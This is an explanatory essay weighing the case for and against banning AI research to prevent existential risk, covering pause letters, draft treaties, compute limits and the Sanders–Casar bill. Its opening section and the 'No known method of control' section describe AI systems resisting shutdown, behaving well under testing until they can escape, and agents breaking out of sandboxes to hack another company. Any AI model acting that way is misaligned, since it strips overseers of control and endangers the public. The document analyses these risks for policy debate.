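# Arguments for and against banning AI research to prevent existential risk

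## What a ban on AI research means and how the dispute began

A ban on AI research is a legal prohibition on developing some class of artificial intelligence, or on doing the research behind it, either indefinitely or until stated conditions are met. Supporters want one because they think sufficiently advanced AI could destroy humanity. No government has enacted such a ban, though legislators in Britain and the United States put forward bills in September 2026. Many opponents share the fear but expect that the work would move abroad or continue in secret, or that careful developers would obey the law and leave the field to careless ones. People on both sides also doubt that AI companies will restrain themselves, since they would lose money and position by doing so.

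### The danger in question

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes some outcomes that people survive, such as a tyranny nobody can ever overthrow.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but campaigners and legislators define it differently. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that has organised much of the campaign for a halt, defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the American legislators Sanders and Casar of their bill, applies the word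 to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would include AGI, so a voter who favours a "superintelligence ban" may be backing a halt well before superintelligence.

The fear of losing control of AI starts with how developers build it. They train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. In training, a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers how the model will behave in a new situation. A very capable system might therefore end up pursuing a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. Staying on, gaining resources and avoiding correction help with almost any goal, so the system would have reason to resist a shutdown even if nobody had built in a wish to survive. If it planned better than people do, it might succeed, and it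 might behave well under testing until it could. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that did it better than people could design an even better machine. Researchers who accept this argument worry that such a cycle would move faster than any work on safety.

### What a ban might cover

A ban on AI "research" could apply at any of several stages between an idea and a widely used product. A legislature could forbid people to publish certain ideas, such as a new training method, which would conflict with free speech and the openness of science. It could forbid experiments, including small ones in which researchers test an idea on a few chips before spending much money on it. It could forbid companies to train large models, which requires thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, housed in a building that inspectors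 can find. Or it could forbid only the release of the finished model.

A rule about release is probably the easiest to enforce, but it does the least to prevent loss of control, because a dangerous model exists before its developer releases it. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test that a law on release alone would not have covered. The computer scientist Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents "were supposed to be in sandboxes", meaning sealed test environments.

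Most proposals target capabilities research, which makes general AI systems more capable, and allow research that makes them safer or applies them to fields such as medicine. These categories overlap, because a researcher who learns why a model fails can use that knowledge to make it safer or more capable, and often does both.

A pause differs from a ban in that its supporters intend it to end. A law's wording may not settle which of the two it is, since a pause that lasts until certain conditions hold can continue indefinitely, and a legislature can repeal a ban. But companies act on what they expect. One that expects to resume in six months keeps its staff and chips, while one that expects never to resume has a reason to sell the chips or move. The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules,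 according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

Bans also differ in whom they bind. A country acting alone can bind only the people, companies and data centres within its borders, and it may lose researchers, money and computing to laboratories elsewhere, which is known as relocation. A treaty would close off more of those destinations, but governments would first have to agree on one, and each would then need verification, a way to gain justified confidence that the others are complying. Campaigners tend to present a national ban as a way to reach a treaty. The *UK ASI Draft Bill*, from the advocacy group ControlAI, describes a domestic prohibition as "a first step toward an international agreement".

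### Compute, FLOP and the H100

Several proposals set their limits by compute, the amount of processing used to train or run an AI system. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. A FLOP count measures the total work done, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

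Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a stock of them into an equivalent number of H100s, after a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second (a million billion) at the precision common in training. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each one achieves 40% of its top speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Take a run of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. A single H100 would need

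10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds,

which is nearly 800 years. Ten thousand H100s would finish in about 29 days. A chip that is twice as fast counts as two H100s, and 5,000 of those would do the same job in the same time.

Compute appeals to people who draft bans because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. A company does know in advance roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, and an inspector could check. But researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a compute threshold that a legislature fixes today will let through more capable models every year.

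### From relinquishment to a prohibition

The dispute is much older than current AI systems. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control, but neither he nor Good campaigned on the idea. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that people stop developing robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale). He feared that the products of all three might copy themselves and spread uncontrollably. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies, he thought, would let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, and corporations were developing them for profit. He expected human-level computing power by about 2030.

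Joy rejected two other solutions. He thought emigrating into space would abandon most of humanity, and the emigrants might well take the problem with them. He also thought defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as what they guarded against. The only option he saw left was what he called relinquishment, or giving up a whole line of research because of its dangers. He acknowledged that this meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

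Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States had unilaterally stopped developing them, reasoning that they took enormous effort to create but that rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them. The treaties of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy admitted that the parallel was strained, because the weapons programmes were military, whereas the technologies he feared had widespread commercial uses. He also observed that verification gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work. He wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale, and he wanted scientists and engineers to take an ethical oath and have the courage to blow the whistle. Within weeks, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismissed his thoughts on relinquishment as unrealistic.

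Joy believed that knowledge alone would be enough and that nobody would need large facilities. So far, this has been wrong for AI, since the strongest models of the 2020s were trained in huge data centres full of specialised chips. This helps his conclusion because a ban could target the data centres and chips, though that may not remain true.

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, overseen by outside auditors. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio,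 one of the founders of modern AI.

The organisers insisted that they were not asking for a ban on research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". Since the letter had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4", the institute's staff suggested a threshold in training compute. As a precedent, they cited scientists' decision to halt experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California set rules under which that work could continue. To the objection that other countries would catch up, the staff replied that six months was too short for that. This is a fair reply for a six-month pause, but it does not answer the objection to a ten-year halt.

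The laboratories did not pause. Some people who shared the worry thought the request was far too small. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued within days for an indefinite halt. The institute moved in that direction with a new statement on 22 October 2025. Its backers included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

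The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a comment quoted by Hardin that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety. It is a ban in the ordinary sense, because it forbids a class of AI until conditions are met. Russell does have a point, because drug laws work in much the same way, forbidding a company to sell a medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe. But a regulator decides whether the company has shown this, and the signatories named nobody to decide when scientists agree or when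 the public has consented.

The institute cited its own poll as evidence on public consent. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5% figure does not show that, because a person can dislike the absence of rules and still want their own country to develop superintelligence first.

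In September 2026 the demand reached legislatures, through the Sanders–Casar bill in Washington and a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Britain. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### Those who see nothing to prevent

Some prominent people in the field reject the premise that AI threatens human extinction. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and now runs the company AMI Labs, told Forlini that he was not worried "at all", and that incidents like the Hugging Face attack were "totally preventable" failures of design and oversight. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October 2026, called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed any slowing of development. He argued that present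 systems mostly reproduce knowledge that people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software, and that no all-powerful AI can appear overnight because progress comes gradually across many fields. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero and preferred existing laws to new regulation. Three days later Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, quoted him as saying that such fears were "not grounded on science". The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and that talk of it does harm once it dominates public debate. He attributed much of the alarm to naive young employees with little engineering experience.

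These arguments are not equally good. Jordan's description does not fit Hinton or Bengio. Huang was answering people who talk of catastrophe within the decade, but even if the chance of one by 2030 is zero, one could still happen by 2040. He also sells the chips that a limit on compute would ration. Only LeCun's argument has substance, since gradual progress would give engineers time to find and fix faults. But his exception for mathematics and software is a problem for his argument, because AI research consists largely of both, and people who fear a runaway cycle expect it to begin there. Better engineering would have contained the agents of 2026, but it may not contain much abler ones. Most of the argument over a ban is among people who think LeCun is wrong about that or are unwilling to bet that he is right, and they disagree widely with one another.

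## The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue mainly from what nobody yet knows how to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gave the best-known version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, made similar cases in 2026. The argument, put together from all of them, runs as follows:

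1. No known method would reliably keep a superintelligence under human control.
2. If people lost control of one, everyone might die, and nobody could undo the mistake.
3. Nobody knows how many advances separate present AI from superintelligence, so nobody can count on stopping at the last safe moment.
4. The only safe course is therefore to stop beforehand.
5. Better methods would eventually let people build a superintelligence on ordinary hardware, where no law could reach them, so the ban has to cover research as well as large training runs.

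Browne and Miotti call only for a ban on developing superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the ban to research. Someone as frightened of AI as they are could still reject any of the five.

### No known method of control

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) defends this premise on the grounds that trained models are poorly understood. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand about 3% of what happens in these models.

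In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Browne makes the same point by comparing superintelligence to the first nuclear test. Before the test in 1945, some of the scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They ran the calculations, found this extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Nobody has done such a calculation for superintelligence, and leading scientists warn that no means of control is in sight. Browne wants good reason to expect safety before the first trial. This is a lot to ask, because the physicists' calculations relied on an existing theory of how nuclei react, and there is no comparable theory of trained AI.

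The events of 2026 support this part of the case. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A leading developer evidently could not control systems well short of superintelligence. That does not prove control is impossible, since these failures may have been preventable.

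Some safety researchers agree that advanced AI is dangerous but think people can learn to control it. They would keep building until they reach the most capable AI they are confident of controlling, then use it to research how to control its successors. Supporters of a ban reply that an AI able to do the hardest parts of that research would already be too capable to trust. Both positions are guesses that nobody can check without building the AI.

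Miotti also replies that even if one scientist solved the problem, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution. This is a good argument for a law, but once a solution exists, the law could require everyone to use it. The claim that there is no known method supports a halt only until somebody finds one. A permanent ban would need the stronger claim that no method can exist, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not make.

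### No second attempt

Engineers usually learn from failure. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and the next design is safer. They can't do this if the first serious failure kills everyone. Browne contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which cannot improve or copy themselves or resist being shut down. He writes that even with those weapons under human command, the world has needed luck to avoid disaster since 1945.

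Because the loss would be permanent, even a modest probability of it is enough to justify waiting. A society that builds the technology too soon may lose everything after that, whereas one that waits can still build it later and loses only the benefits of the intervening years. This argument holds as long as people learn something useful while they wait. It favours delay over a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits for good. If superintelligence could ever be made safe, never building it might itself count as a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

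Delaying advanced AI has its own dangers. Some people argue that advanced AI would lower total existential risk by protecting humanity from other threats, such as engineered pandemics. For that objection to succeed, those threats would have to pose more risk during the delay than the delay avoids. Few people who find Yudkowsky and Soares even half convincing would accept that they do.

A more serious objection is that early losses of control may be small enough to survive and learn from, as humanity survived the escape of the agents in 2026. Miotti rejects this in a later article. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The account by Yudkowsky and colleagues suggests one reason for his impatience, which is that a warning is of little use if people hear of it three months late. OpenAI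 did not give even a partial explanation until the end of July, and the public learned only in August that the events were much worse than the company had first implied. However, legislators in two countries proposed bills for a ban within weeks of those disclosures, so warnings may be more useful than Miotti allows.

### An unknown distance

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know when superintelligence will arrive. In *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that AI might need one more breakthrough, or five, before it can do AI research and build something smarter than itself.

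Some developers think superintelligence is close. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote that the hardest part of building systems smarter than humans was probably already done. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Wang was persuaded by the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had stood for 167 years. Wang has a commercial interest in saying that superintelligence is close. But he also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI that improved itself without limits, a concern that does not obviously serve that interest.

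Dangerous abilities can also turn up before anyone expects them. By March 2026, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" an ability in its model Mythos to hack at the level of a nation state. The company withheld the model from wide release in April, and Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. The example supports both sides, because the ability seems to have surprised Anthropic, but the company did notice it before releasing the model. That would be too late for a model that could escape during testing.

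People who accept that nobody knows how far away superintelligence is may still prefer to approach it slowly and keep watch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress, published a plan for doing so with colleagues in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence gradually. The companies would disclose everything except their models' weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so that outsiders could check their work. In September, Amodei published an essay asking the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it,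 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it more cautiously.

Slowing AI research leaves more time between steps, but someone still has to recognise the last safe one, and supporters of a ban doubt that anyone could. Their doubt is reasonable, but superintelligence could also be fifty breakthroughs away, in which case a ban today would forgo decades of benefits to prevent something that was not about to happen. Not knowing how far away superintelligence is gives a reason to stop soon, but has no bearing on how long the halt should last.

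### Why the ban would reach research

The proposal to outlaw research is the most contentious part of the case, and it depends on how progress happens in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, which they believe set off the whole development of large language models. In it, researchers at Google described a design called the transformer. Earlier language models mostly processed text one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before, so chips built to do many calculations at once stood partly idle. A transformer processes all the words of a training passage together, using large multiplications that such chips do very quickly. This made it practical to train far bigger models on hardware that companies could already buy.

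Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a few more papers like that might allow people to train dangerous AI on widely available consumer machines. Governments would then have to police ordinary computers, and they would fail sooner. The If Anyone Builds It piece *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* uses this to argue for acting early. Meaningful AI development on a laptop may be possible in ten years, but only if research on chips and algorithms continues. If that research stops now, the controls would not have to be more intrusive for most people than those on nuclear technology.

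Training costs have already fallen a long way. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay by Leahy and Alfour for ControlAI, cites an estimate by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the language model GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent would now cost about $73, a 589-fold fall. Suppose a dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP today. A thousand H100s, each achieving 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 79 years to train it. If better methods cut the requirement by the same factor, to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, those chips would finish in 49 days, and the run would fall below a legal limit of 10^25 FLOP.

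The figures for GPT-2 probably exaggerate the threat. Part of the saving came from better chips, and reproducing an old model cheaply is easier than building something new. But a gain smaller than 589-fold can still be enough to get round a fixed limit.

Someone could accept all this and still think that a limit on training is enough, provided that governments keep lowering it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Miotti co-wrote, proposes such a limit and says that its thresholds will have to fall as algorithms improve. This would work for some years, but if research continued, the limit would eventually fall to the level of ordinary computers, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to avoid. Article VIII of their draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It*, therefore restricts research into training methods for consumer hardware.

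Miotti's 2026 case has a gap at the same point. He warns that within a few years superintelligence may need so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible, and he concludes that governments must sign a treaty before then. But algorithms would keep improving after they signed, so a treaty that relies on monitoring data centres would stop working on roughly the schedule he fears unless it also slowed the research. Leahy and Alfour come closer to addressing this, since they would regulate and monitor the "precursors" of superintelligence, including techniques.

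Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might form underground networks. They guess that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. They offer no evidence for the figure, and their comparison with enriching uranium in a garage makes enforcement look too easy, because thinking about algorithms requires no material comparable to uranium. But the law could slow the field without catching everyone, because researchers who cannot publish, raise money or hire openly will make less progress.

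### Whether people can hold a technology back

Stopping beforehand is safe only if people can stop. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, took up that question three months before the open letter of 2023. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people worried about extinction had dismissed slowing AI down without examining the idea. In her view, they were willing to try to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, but thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade many people not to build a dangerous one. Grace did not argue for a ban and had no firm view on whether anyone should slow AI research, though she thought the first guess should be "probably".

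Her main evidence is a list of valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. By her account, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Human genetic modification may be the closest parallel to AI. It could make a country more competitive, yet very different countries have held back without any explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

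Grace also thinks people overrate the economic forces behind technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

The list shows that restraint is common and that it can lead to many deaths. It gives weaker support for a ban on superintelligence, because most of the cases involve delay or partial limits, and the authorities punished the Chinese scientist only after he had produced the gene-edited babies. A few gene-edited children do not endanger humanity, but one superintelligence would if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Grace answers this kind of worry by arguing that people wrongly treat a rule as worthless if it fails to stop every dangerous project. That is a good defence of slowing down, which was her subject, but a ban meant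 to prevent even one superintelligence has to meet a higher standard.

The usual reply to any call for restraint is that somebody else will build the technology first. Grace tests it with a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. She then adds a chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each player 10. The average results are:

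| | No risk of doom | 50% risk | Certain doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds | Builder +9, other −10 | Builder −1, other −10 | Builder −11, other −10 |
| Both build | −1 each | −6 each | −11 each |

A player does better by building if there is no risk and by abstaining if doom is certain, regardless of what the other player does. If the probability of doom is 50%, each player does best by copying the other. If the probability is *p*, a player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p*, so starting a race is worthwhile only when *p* is below 45%. If the rival is already building, a player can expect −1 − 10*p* from joining in and −10 from abstaining, so joining is better until *p* reaches 90%.

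Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. Extinction is surely worse than 10 times the cost of building AI, and if it were a loss of 200 units, starting a race would be worthwhile only when *p* was below about 4%. The 90% figure would stay the same, because a player who joins a race already faces the same risk of doom from the rival. In this game, then, fear of doom deters players from starting a race much more than from joining one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* from If Anyone Builds It, that a country that understood the threat would have no incentive to rush ahead. This is true if doom is nearly certain, but Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at only 5–10%.

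A treaty is meant to keep both players from building. Miotti argues that governments could enforce one because so few companies can supply the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them, and Nvidia designs most of them. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one centre in the United Arab Emirates. Member countries could respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

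Miotti cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, noting that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But non-proliferation was meant to stop the weapons from spreading, and several more countries acquired them anyway. The world survived because those countries chose not to use them. Miotti himself says a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, so its owners would not have that choice.

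### How long the halt would last

Most of these writers want a prohibition that could end. Browne signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement and adopts its two conditions for lifting the prohibition. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, would halt dangerous development until it can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. That condition is demanding because someone might discover how to control a superintelligence without settling which government or company should control it.

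A pause with a fixed end date fits the argument badly, because it may end before the method is found. But a halt that depends on proof of safety might never end. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asked how anyone could prove that a superintelligence was safe without first building one. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he thought the prohibition would therefore require an official body to build a superintelligence, and would give a group of governments control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that arrangement, and their treaty would bar governments from building superintelligence too. They could answer Ball's question with Browne's example of the physicists of 1945, who judged the danger to the atmosphere before they had exploded anything. But they would first need a theory of AI good enough to support such a judgment, and until one exists, the halt they propose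 would work as a permanent ban.

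## What the proposed bans would prohibit

The most complete plan for such a halt is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It sets exact limits on training and on chips, though they call the numbers best guesses and expect governments to revise them. The Sanders–Casar bill in Washington and Sobel's bill in London would each bind only one country. The draft agreement defines forbidden AI mainly by the amount of computing used to build it, whereas the American bill defines it by what a system can do. Many of the practical objections to a ban depend on which definition it uses.

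### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement. It would act by consensus, so either country could block a decision. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would oversee inspections and propose the detailed rules. The body's head could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

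Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because members could buy AI chips and run them under supervision, while the coalition would normally refuse to sell any to outsiders. Including Taiwan, where TSMC makes its chips, would be difficult because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

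### Limits on training, chips and research

The agreement would treat training runs differently according to their size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors; approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

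Inspectors from either country could refuse any training run in the middle band, anywhere in the coalition. A Canadian university would therefore need a Chinese official's approval to train a medium-sized model. The Technical Body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, and could allow some of these runs to exceed 10^24 FLOP.

The upper limit is low enough to forbid repeating a training run that one company has already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly three times the limit. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten times the limit, and crossing it only triggers extra duties. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, and because they wanted a margin for better training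 methods.

The separate limit on existing models would restrict how much people could improve them. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many, which no treaty could recall.

Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce any of this. Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger building and use them remotely. Nobody could transfer a chip without 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. The coalition would track new chips from the factory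 onwards, and the council could cap annual production worldwide. The coalition would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find hidden clusters.

The 16-chip limit follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At that rate, 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could easily carry out a small training run. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take them about two years.

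Companies could keep running their existing AI at the declared sites. A current version of ChatGPT, for example, would remain available. Inspectors would check that companies were using the chips to answer users and not to train new AI. If the inspectors could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run over many sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Some of this work would be "controlled", meaning it could continue if governments monitored it and the Technical Body could review it. The rest would be "prohibited", and members could not allow anyone to do, fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance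 general abilities.

The draft leaves it to a division of the Technical Body to sort topics into controlled and prohibited, and the division could later move the boundary. A researcher with an idea for cheaper training can therefore tell from the text that the idea is restricted, but not whether working on it would mean supervision or a criminal charge. This part of the agreement would intrude most on ordinary scientists and is the least complete, though some vagueness is unavoidable in a rule about discoveries that nobody has made yet.

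Scher and colleagues' main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. It is unclear whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A law against publishing algorithms would probably face the same challenge from far more people, because AI researchers have long published openly.

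### Violations and the end of the halt

If the council found that a member had broken the rules, it could demand closer monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII would also let any member act on its own, against members and non-members, if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. It could sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy a data centre by military force, but except in an emergency it would first have to try milder measures, such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

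The article would require such attacks to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

The council acts by consensus, so it could hardly rule against the United States or China, or order an inspection of their sites, unless the country concerned agreed. These are the two countries most able to build a superintelligence, and the agreement would restrain each mainly through what the other was prepared to do alone.

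Scher and colleagues think the halt could last for decades. Before lifting it, they would want safety researchers to have a record of solving control problems over several years, and experts to agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse. They suggest a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI cautiously as another condition, so companies would not simply go back to competing. Governments might add other conditions, such as a remedy for mass unemployment. Even after scientists were satisfied, either the United States or China could veto an end to the halt, and the other would then have to choose between waiting and withdrawing.

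### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is now before the US Senate as S. 5493. It defines superintelligence as a system that either surpasses human cognitive ability across many fields or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors seem to have changed the first part. In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar included systems that merely match human performance. Three weeks later, when they unveiled the bill itself, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both described it as covering systems that exceed human ability. The earlier wording could have made OpenAI's Astra model illegal. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman,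 said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The second part of the definition is also loosely worded. In the summary, disempowering humanity includes "undermining the U.S. government". A system far short of superintelligence might arguably do that by writing effective propaganda.

The bill's pause on advanced AI would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence issued rules and they took effect. The sponsors' summary gives no figure for how advanced a system must be for the pause to apply. The administration in office would control the length of the pause. It could end the pause quickly by issuing weak rules or prolong it by taking years to write strict ones. Once the rules were in force, a company would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get the department's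 approval before releasing it.

A company that broke the law could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

Like the draft agreement, the bill calls for international restrictions. According to Roll Call, the new department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence, and the summary mentions export controls as another means. The American prohibition would not depend on those agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

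Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has spoken against a "globalist scheme to control" AI and describes the technology as a race that America is winning. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. A few employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current course. Among the industry's critics, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime sceptic of the AI companies, opposes the bill, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors but called for something "more measured".

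### The British bill

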